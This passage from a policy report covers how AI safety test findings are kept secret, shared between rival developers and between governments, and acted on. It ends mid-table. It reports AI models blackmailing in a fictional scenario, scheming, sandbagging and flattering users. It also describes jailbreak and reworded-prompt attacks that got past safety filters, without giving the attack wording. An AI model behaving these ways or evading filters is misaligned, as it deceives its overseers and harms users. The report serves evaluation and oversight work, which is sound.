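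A pilot with real secrets followed in November 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Google ran a second test with Singapore's AI safety institute, using private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. The paper shows how the secrecy worked, but it gives no scores, so readers can't tell from it how safe the model was.

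AVERI's protection had gaps. A developer's code for running a model can itself be a trade secret, but an assessor who cannot read the code cannot be sure that it does not copy the questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose hiding the secret parts while software verifies that they use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. In the pilot, AVERI accepted that it could not have all of Google's code checked, because the code depended on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace.

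Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In this case, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI depended heavily on the company it was hiding its prompts from. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, adds that current enclaves trade resistance to physical attacks for speed, so users have to trust the cloud provider to guard the machines. A neutral provider would suit assessors better, but the developer would then have to trust that provider with its model.

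The pilot still goes well beyond the GPT-2 trial, because a company risked a commercial model and an assessor risked unused questions. The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work. Legal agreements and code review take more effort, and nobody has yet run this kind of assessment on a model large enough to need many machines. Even with an enclave, someone still has to sort the results and decide what to publish.

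### Sorting one finding

An invented case shows how the sorting could work. Before a company called Northfield releases a chatbot, an outside assessor tests it on 60 private chemistry questions. With the safeguards off, the model answers 43 correctly, while human experts average 35. With the safeguards on, a filter should block all 60, but it misses 12 when the assessor rewords them in a certain way. Northfield had tested the filter only on questions in their original wording. It retrains the filter, which then blocks all 60 questions in a new set reworded the same way.

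| Part of the finding | Public | Other developers | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and expert scores, version tested, budget | At release | At release | Before release |
| Filter missed 12 of 60, then none of 60 | After the repair | After the repair | At once |
| Northfield had not tested reworded questions | After the repair | After the repair | At once |
| The wording that got past the filter | Not until other developers have checked their filters | After the repair | At once |
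| The topics on which the model was most helpful | Never | Never | At once |
| How Northfield retrained the filter | After an agreed period | After an agreed period | At once, in confidence |

The wording is a security detail. Other developers may have the same weakness, so they should get the wording as soon as Northfield is safe. The public can have it once those developers have had time to check for the weakness. The list of topics would help an attacker choose what to ask even after Northfield repairs its filter, so only the institute receives it. Other developers can have their own specialists test the same field instead. The retraining method is a trade secret, which the institute can examine without passing it on.

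The assessor could then publish a short statement: "The filter missed 12 of 60 reworded chemistry questions. After a repair, it blocked all 60 in a new set. A government institute has seen the wording and the topics and confirms that they support this account." It would be wrong to add that the problem is solved, because a filter that still missed 5% of such questions would have a nearly 5% chance (0.95^60) of blocking 60 in a row. The result suggests a miss rate below about 5%, and only for this kind of rewording.

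Northfield might ask the assessor to leave its name out of the warning to other developers. Those developers would still guess it was Northfield if the warning arrived in the same week as the public statement.

### What a redacted claim costs its readers

A member of the public who reads that statement can check little beyond the arithmetic. The rewording may be one an ordinary user would try or one that took an expert weeks to find, and the risks would be quite different. The assessor should say which it was, and can do so without revealing the wording, but readers would still have to trust the assessor or the institute.

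With attestation, readers have to trust the attester instead of the developer. This helps only if the attester has read the withheld material and has no stake in the answer. Attestation also makes STREAM scores harder to compare, because a developer that published nearly everything may score the same as one that relied on attestation. Graders could fix this by counting attested criteria separately.

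Mistakes are also likely to last longer when fewer people can look for them. METR found the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey only because it could question the company privately, and readers of the published risk report could not have found it. Redactions also tend to remove the best evidence, as they did in METR's October study, so readers may see only the weaker part of a good argument and reasonably doubt its conclusion.

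Assessors could reduce these drawbacks by listing each removal with its reason, the conclusion it affects and a date for reviewing it. The date would come after the repair for a security flaw, and the contract could set it for a trade secret. OpenAI's two-year limit does not set a date for trade secrets, because it exempts them. The few details that would always help an attacker would have no review date, but readers could still see how many there were.

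## Sharing lessons between competing companies

In the Northfield example, other developers got the details of the attack as soon as the company had repaired its filter. A real company has reasons both to send its rivals such a warning and to keep quiet.

Warnings are most useful when several companies have the same weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had incidents in tests that one contractor, Irregular, ran for them, so the first company to notice could have warned the other three. Companies also have a reason to warn competitors, because a serious accident at one could damage public trust in all of them. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's frontier red team, told US lawmakers that companies need channels to warn one another and the government, Axios reported.

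Suppose six companies each find a different flaw every year, and each flaw affects all six companies' models. If everyone reports, each company gives one warning and receives five. But a company that stays silent also receives five, so the arrangement lasts only if members can see who contributes and object to those who don't.

Warnings can also harm the company that gives them. Telling rivals that an unreleased model has a dangerous new cyber ability reveals how strong the model is, and they may guess that a launch is near. A written warning could also become evidence in a lawsuit. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or losing their competitive advantage. The Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing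 separate from the incident reports that companies must send to an authority, and to discuss near misses mainly through the voluntary channel. This would suit its members, who would have less to report to regulators, but companies would probably share less if every exchange could trigger a legal duty.

### What US competition law allows

Competition law limits what rivals may agree on, but US authorities have already considered a similar case in cybersecurity. In a 2014 statement, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of technical information, such as signs of an attack and defences against it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. This assurance did not cover sharing information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

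By that standard, a company could probably tell a rival about an attack on its filters. An agreement between the two to delay their next models would be much riskier, because a court could see it as competitors restricting output. A warning about what an unreleased model can do falls between these cases, since it has a safety purpose but also reveals something about a future product.

Several current and former officials doubt that companies need an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who used to head the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Companies can also ask the department to review a planned collaboration.

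Legal uncertainty may still discourage companies from sharing. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, asked Congress in June for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share, in *The AI Security Landscape*. Legis1's account of the same hearing reports him as saying that antitrust constraints had prevented even basic conversations about countering adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities without its safeguards. Yet a marketing post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been sharing ways to detect distillation through the Forum since April. Both accounts are second-hand. They would be compatible if the companies had exchanged technical signs of copying but avoided discussing a joint response, which is roughly where the line would fall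 under the 2014 statement.

Congress may clarify how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists a House bill on this question, which was introduced on 23 July and has co-sponsors from both parties.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum received the task of setting up secure information-sharing when it was founded in July 2023. It took until March 2025 for all its members to sign an agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as voluntary and deliberately narrow. The six companies now taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share three kinds of information:

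- vulnerabilities and other flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, including who is trying to steal or manipulate models and how to recognise them;
- capabilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for instance through biological weapons, cyberattacks or models acting autonomously.

The Forum's examples of flaws all involve attacks on models or their safeguards, so it is unclear whether a badly configured test environment, like the one at Irregular, would count as a flaw.

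Members exchange information confidentially, under legal and technical arrangements that the Forum set up to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Recipients may use it only for nine listed safety or security purposes. For example, a company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival may use it to test and strengthen its own safeguards, but not to make its product more attractive. This restriction is harder to apply to general knowledge than to files, because staff who learn what a rival's model can do will still know it when they plan their own.

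Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler procedure. It helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users. In its public accounts of the current system, the Forum does not say whether every member receives every item, or how quickly.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. In May it called the first year's results promising and said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

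The Forum gave no figures, however, and the text of the agreement is not public. Outsiders cannot tell how many items members shared, whether one company supplied most of them, or how many led to a fix. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each kind of information, the typical time from discovery to warning, and the percentage of warnings that led to a change. Combined totals for all six members would reveal little about any one of them.

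The Forum plans to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. Until that happens, a developer such as xAI depends on other contacts or on what members publish.

### Advice without names

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes a series of technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. The first, published in April 2025, covers capability assessments, and the fourth covers outside assessors. The reports draw mainly on members' practices but do not attribute them to particular companies. The Forum calls the first report a "field-wide perspective".

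In that report, the Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check that a low score does not come from refusals or sandbagging. Any tester can follow this advice, and a company can contribute to it without admitting that it once misread a score. But readers do not learn which companies make this check, how often refusals misled them, or how much the scores changed. Readers therefore cannot judge how much effort the check deserves, and nobody can ask a particular company whether it follows the advice.

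OpenAI and Anthropic published that kind of detail about each other's models in August 2025.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public API, the interface through which outside software calls a model. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters would not interrupt the tests. The results therefore apply more to the models themselves than to products such as ChatGPT, which have further protections.

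*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. An AI agent played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, and a Claude model scored the results. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude followed instructions in the right order of priority, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, or schemed. For the scheming tests, it used 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research and ran each 100 times.

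| Test | Run by | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping simulated users do harm | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped more readily than Claude Opus 4; o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more cautious | Some outside filters were off |
| Refusing harmless requests | Anthropic | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The scenarios were extreme |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3 in 9% of samples, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had changed the scenario for these two models |
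| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for o3 and both Claude models | The test could not separate them |
| Jailbreaks, 60 questions in about 20 versions each | OpenAI | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | Most of the gap came from scoring errors |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 gave more right answers but also more wrong ones | The models do very well when they can search |
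| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates | Most scenarios had been developed against OpenAI's own smaller models |

Anthropic found no severe misalignment in any of the models, but some worrying behaviour in all of them. All except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. In its summary, Anthropic rates o3 and o4-mini as aligned at least as well as its own models overall, but it later describes o4-mini as worse on many measures, including misuse. The ranking also depended on the test, as o3 was no better than the Claude models when a second auditing agent chose its own lines of attack.

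The factual questions show why the Forum's advice about refusals matters. On one of the two tests, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of correct to incorrect answers. Much of the difference between them was in how often they guessed instead of declining to answer. A tester who counted only correct answers would have concluded that Claude knew much less than o3.

Both companies had a commercial interest in the comparison, but each also reported results that favoured its rival. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI's staff read answers by hand and discovered that their automatic grader had scored Claude unfairly. These admissions make the reports more credible, though each company chose its own tests and saw the other's results before publication.

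Anthropic learned that its test setup put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. It had built the setup for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. The setup also did not keep the models' reasoning from one turn to the next, which may have lowered o3's and o4-mini's scores on a test of hidden sabotage. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning. It concluded that working directly with another developer can expose blind spots but takes a lot of organising, and that publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

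OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run, but thought that a more standard harness would make future rounds easier and that the US and UK government institutes could help with this. It also valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, which covered situations its own tests did not emphasise. Problems with its jailbreak grader reinforced OpenAI's view that researchers need to read the answers themselves.

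Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. Both reports came out on 27 August 2025, so they cannot show whether the companies later repeated the exercise.

### Direct exchange, an industry body or a common assessor

Direct contact should be the fastest way to give an urgent warning, because a researcher can call a colleague at the other company. It works less well for a flaw that affects many companies, since someone has to contact each one and settle the terms. Forum members have already agreed on terms, which should save time, but the Forum has not published how long its warnings take. An assessor shared by several companies is usually slower. METR, for example, published its Frontier Risk Report about two months after it stopped collecting evidence. A shared assessor also cannot pass one company's secrets to another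 without permission, so rivals may learn only what the public does.

Companies may be most candid with an outside assessor, because it has no competing model to sell. Four companies gave METR their models' raw reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out tests of OpenAI's models that required access to their raw reasoning. The Forum's confidentiality should also encourage candour, but a member may hesitate to reveal an embarrassing flaw to five rivals, even if it might tell one.

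Of the three, the Forum's exchange is the hardest for the public to check. OpenAI and Anthropic named the models and published results, including faults in their own methods. METR published its conclusions, though not all the evidence. The Forum's exchange is better suited to sharing attacks that are still dangerous to publish, but the public needs published findings, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic or from METR, to learn how well companies manage their risks.

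### Arrangements since September 2026

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded outside evaluators, common safety standards and international coordination on the pace of AI development. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay, and that critics called the informal agreement a cartel. Anthropic and OpenAI were still releasing new products in early October.

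Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on safety with its two main competitors. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said this work had been going on for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The collaboration therefore probably began before Amodei's call and was not a response to it.

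On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, describes the accord's four parts as monitoring models, giving an internal team the power to verify safety, using an outside auditor and assigning a board committee to oversee the process. Each company can do all four without involving the others, so the accord does little to help them share findings. It also has no deadlines or penalties.

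An agreement to slow development would raise the harder legal question. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that it could count as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections, including those for joint research, would only partly cover it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption would protect the leading companies from competition. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies would need special protection to coordinate the release of new capabilities. In the meantime, Mondaq advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of competitively sensitive information and keep making their own decisions. Under that advice, two companies could warn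 each other about the same dangerous flaw, but each would have to decide for itself whether to delay its model.

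## Sharing results between governments

Government institutes do not compete for customers, so the competition law that makes companies cautious about sharing results hardly affects them. But an institute may have promised a developer to keep its findings confidential, and some of its test questions would help an attacker or reveal what its government knows about attackers.

### What one institute can give another

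Test software is the easiest thing to share. The AI Security Institute published Inspect, its program for running and scoring tests, as open source, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute uses Moonshot, another public toolkit. A foreign institute can use either without a developer's consent or a security clearance.

Test designs are nearly as easy to share, unless their contents are dangerous. A test of biological knowledge, for example, may contain correct answers to questions about making a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper by Canada's AI Safety Institute published by the country's industry ministry (ISED), proposes letting evaluators share such datasets with vetted recipients who have a legitimate need. Everyone else would get an account of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Designs based on intelligence about particular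 attackers would normally require a security clearance as well.

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public and report the score. Only the developer can give access to an unreleased model, and its agreement with an institute determines who may see the results. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mentions voluntary agreements the company made with the US and UK institutes in August 2024. An institute in a third country would need its own agreement, or OpenAI's permission to join one of the US or UK institute's tests.

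### The US and UK tests of 2024, and cooperation since

The US and UK institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and then began setting up joint testing. They first shared results in November 2024, for an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that both had tested the model before its release but run "separate but complementary tests" of its biological, cyber and software abilities and its safety. MLex found only US results on biology.

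Before a government relies on another's test results, it needs to know whether both governments' teams would get the same score on the same test. Separate tests cannot show this, although they can show whether two teams reach similar conclusions using different methods.

In *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, Hersey (2024) doubted that the cooperation would last. The UK seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit their models, and the future of the US institute was uncertain. The US and UK institutes both survived under new names, and in 2025 they tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic.

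Governments now also share methods through an international network of institutes, which the UK has coordinated since December 2025. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the practices members had agreed on. The network's guidance builds on a US document, NIST AI 800-2. In 2025 the UK led cyber tests that used software written by CAISI, the US institute, although the US was not listed as a participant.

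### The network's three joint exercises

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

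Members have run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test together. The results for particular models were secondary.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual questions |
| February 2025 | All members except the US, with Singapore leading | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, crime and jailbreaks |
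| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | All members except the US, with Singapore leading | Two as agents and two as judges, all unnamed | 9 | 156 per language |
| July 2025, cyber | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them | Two unnamed open models | None compared | 119 hacking puzzles |

### Differences in set-up

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. All three showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same examples, but the US institute measured 96.4% correct answers and the Singapore institute 89.9%.

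The teams found the cause by exchanging code and output logs and reading the transcripts together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Their programs extracted the final answer differently and allowed answers of different lengths. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK. A government that had received only the 89.9% figure would have thought the model weaker than it was and could not have found the mistake.

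The scores differed more on the reading test, and no correction could remove the gap. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The US wrote more detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt, which raised the score to 82.7. Each score was right for its own set-up, so the institutes concluded that reporting the whole range would describe the model better than any single score.

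In the cyber tests of the third exercise, the institutes varied one setting at a time. Each model got ten attempts at every puzzle, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Attempts after the fifth barely reduced the uncertainty.

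Doubling the token budget hardly helped, even though Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of the harder puzzles it failed. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model that runs out of tokens would have succeeded with more. A larger budget may still help a stronger model, since UK AISI later saw large gains from a tenfold increase. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommends first measuring how a comparable model's success rate changes with the budget.

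The summary also warns that the models ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the faults may have lowered the scores.

The two published accounts of these tests contradict each other on one point. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at a higher temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while Model F was unaffected. UK AISI reports the reverse. The labels are probably swapped in one account, but because the models are anonymous, outsiders cannot rerun the test to find out which.

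### Differences in translation

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) concludes that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreak prompts were acceptable. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

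A correctly translated prompt may still be a poor test. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This change of jurisdiction made some malicious-use prompts invalid. Machine translation also kept slipping into Mandarin, so the translators had to correct it heavily. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and cultural references to each language, although this makes it harder to say that two countries have run the same test.

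Testing agents was harder because the institutes also had to translate the agents' tools, which are small programs. The members agreed to follow the way programmers who speak each language write code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and reviewers then learned little about whether the agent would have behaved safely. The institutes checked the translations by hand but could not fully test every translated function.

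### Differences in scoring

An AI judge also scored the answers in the second exercise. Human reviewers disagreed with it in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. For instance, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and cautious, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user.

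Agents were harder to judge because a scorer has to assess a series of actions as well as a final answer. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers but stricter in Mandarin, so an institute cannot correct another country's automated scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

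People also disagreed about what counted as safe, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Seah and colleagues advise settling such cases before scoring begins.

Agents using one model passed 46% of tasks on average, and those using the other passed 23%, much less than the chat models in the second exercise. Part of this gap may reflect inability, because agents could also fail a harmless task by refusing it or using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. To know how often agents commit fraud, a government would need separate rates for harmful and harmless tasks, which the report also recommends.

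The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a modest difference between two languages could easily be due to chance.

### The network's first guidance

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to keep the scoring rules and graders the same whenever they compare results. Like OpenAI's playbook, it lets the set-up vary between models when the aim is to find the most each can do. It also tells evaluators to check automatic grading against human judgement on a representative sample.

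Under this rule, the three institutes could have kept their different prompts for the reading test if each had been trying to measure the model's best performance, but they could not have claimed from the scores that one prompt showed the model's typical ability.

The guidance covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out red teaming, agents, assessment by specialists, studies of how much a model helps people, and how to interpret results. Conclusions about dangerous capabilities often depend on these. The network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance.

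### Why methods cross borders more easily than results

The network's exercises mostly used public benchmarks, and its members knew that two of the first three benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between leading models. All the models in the first two exercises and in the cyber tests had open weights. Starting with public benchmarks and open-weight models was sensible because the teams could compare every line of code and output without exposing anything sensitive. But the exercises give little evidence of how well the institutes would share a finding that an unreleased model can help someone make a weapon.

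A test finding could reveal a hazardous method, a trade secret or what a government knows about its enemies. A government might also see a weakness in another country's software, or a model that can exploit it, as useful for spying. Governments are especially reluctant to share national-security expertise, which AI Security Institute staff say is one of the main things government evaluators can add to testing.

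ISED would let evaluators send jailbreak methods securely to government institutes such as the network's members. It also wants evaluators to keep a large share of their test questions private, so a partner institute that received those questions would have to protect them equally well.

A result on its own is of limited use to the government that receives it, as Singapore's first mathematics score shows. It should at least come with a measure of uncertainty. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better. Institutes could go further by practising the full method together on harmless questions. Each could then run its own secret questions and share only the score and the interval.

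*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes sorting information into what the two institutes should share with the network, what they should withhold, and what they should decide on case by case. It also recommends monitoring the factors behind these decisions, because those factors change.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Governments can also learn about companies from what the companies publish. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) then created a voluntary reporting framework with advice from leading AI developers, according to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*. Companies that use it describe how they carry out the code's 11 actions, including how they assess risks, report incidents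 and share information.

*Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records that the OECD published responses from the first 19 companies in April 2025. The first round eventually produced 25 reports.

The answers in OpenAI's report vary widely in detail. On how it tests models, the company explained that more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had worked on GPT-4o, with access to different versions of the model for several months before its release. When asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks, it answered "yes" without saying how many reports it received, who sent them or whether they changed anything.

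OpenAI also said it ran some tests in environments with restricted access, logging and monitoring. That answer may have been accurate at the time, 15 months before the Hugging Face attack, but it gave readers no way to judge how well the environments could contain a more capable model.

Companies decide whether to take part and how fully to answer, so their reports are a poor basis for ranking them. The reports can still help a government decide what to ask next. The OECD could make them easier to compare by asking for a few figures, such as how many days outside testers had and how many incident reports led to a change.

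In March 2026 the OECD invited organisations to join a pilot of version 2.0 of its reporting framework (*Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, 2026). The final version followed on 28 May. According to the OECD (2026), it should make reporting easier, especially for small and medium-sized firms. The OECD also welcomes reports from organisations that deploy or supply AI systems (*Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). This will probably bring in more companies, but only a few firms develop the most capable models. Governments would learn more about severe risks from greater detail in those firms' reports than from many new reports by small firms.

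### Countries outside the network

A country outside the network can read its guidance and the Hiroshima reports, download the test software and run its own tests on open models, but it cannot count on receiving confidential findings. If members learn of a jailbreak for a model that runs on the developer's servers, the developer's fix protects users everywhere. Fixing an open-weight model does not replace the copies people already have, so this may be the case where an outside country most needs a warning and is least likely to get one.

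The network also runs tests in the languages its members can provide. The third exercise included Hindi and Telugu, but India is not a member, so institutes from other countries decided which answers were acceptable. Kenya, the only African member, translated prompts into Kiswahili and wrote ten fraud tasks. Non-member countries have less influence over which harms the tests cover.

Some policy experts want "middle powers", possibly led by Canada, to set safety rules together. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that experts and officials privately doubt whether the US is acting in good faith. The coalition could share testers and translators, but it would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

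### The channel between the United States and China

China is also outside the network, but it has begun to discuss AI directly with the US. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as reported in Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The US said both sides agreed to that term. China said it valued the US's use of the term, but its own statement of 26 September refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

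A channel for reporting incidents requires less trust between governments than joint testing. One government can warn the other that an AI agent has escaped into outside networks without revealing a test question, a score or anything about how the model works. The two governments would still have to agree on which incidents to report and how quickly. Each also depends on its companies to notice incidents and report them.

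## Whether findings lead to changes

A warning reduces risk only if the company or government that receives it acts on it. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to count how often that happens. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, relies on public statements by companies and governments.

### How the researchers counted

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, they kept the 211 (19%) that were adverse and empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might pose a credible safety hazard according to the developers' own public safety frameworks. Using these frameworks was a good choice because a developer would find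 it hard to argue that it never considered such a hazard important.

Of these findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had described it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0%).

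Governments did not do much better. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those 40 involved binding action.

### What a missing response can mean

Suppose an assessor reports that a filter misses a certain kind of request. The company might ignore the report, fix the filter without saying so, announce "improved filters" without mentioning the assessor, or publish its reasons for leaving the filter alone. The Belfer Center study would count all four as no response, even though the company neglects the report only in the first case.

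The true number of findings that led to a repair could therefore be far higher than 25. If companies quietly repaired one in five of the other 154, the total would be about 56, or 31% of the significant findings. If they repaired half, the total would be 102, or 57%. The study's data cannot show which figure is closer.

Relying on published reports also affects the result, because developers can change a model most easily before release, when confidentiality is strictest. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that some assessors need the company's approval to publish results from that period. Some findings that companies acted on will therefore never have appeared in a published report. But a company can also withhold approval to keep an unfixed weakness from being published, so it is unclear whether the 86% overstates or understates how often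 companies fail to act on findings.

Companies also had little time to respond to the newest findings, since the study came out less than three months after the end of August. A separate figure for findings at least a year old would help distinguish companies that respond slowly from those that don't respond at all.

The classification also involves judgement, especially about which responses are proportionate. For example, a company that blocks one reported jailbreak may not have fixed the general weakness behind it. But the researchers would need to have misjudged 65 of the 154 cases for the share without a response to fall below half, so disagreement about individual findings is unlikely to overturn the result. Dropping the requirement that companies credit the finding could change the result much more, because it would affect many cases at once.

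Casper also co-wrote the papers by Charnock and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues, which both call for more outside assessment. The reports and the companies' responses are public, so other researchers could check for bias by classifying a sample of the same findings.

These objections do not weaken the study as a measure of what outsiders can verify. For most of the serious findings, readers cannot confirm that the developer did anything because of them. The study accordingly concludes that public evidence of consistent responses from developers is lacking. Other developers also cannot copy fixes they don't know about. Even the 25 documented responses rest on the companies' own accounts, and a company can announce a safeguard that does not work.

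### Changes that developers credit to outsiders

Several developers have publicly credited outsiders with a change, and the assessors' accounts of the same work usually support them only in part.

| Outside work | What the developer says | What the assessor says |
|---|---|---|
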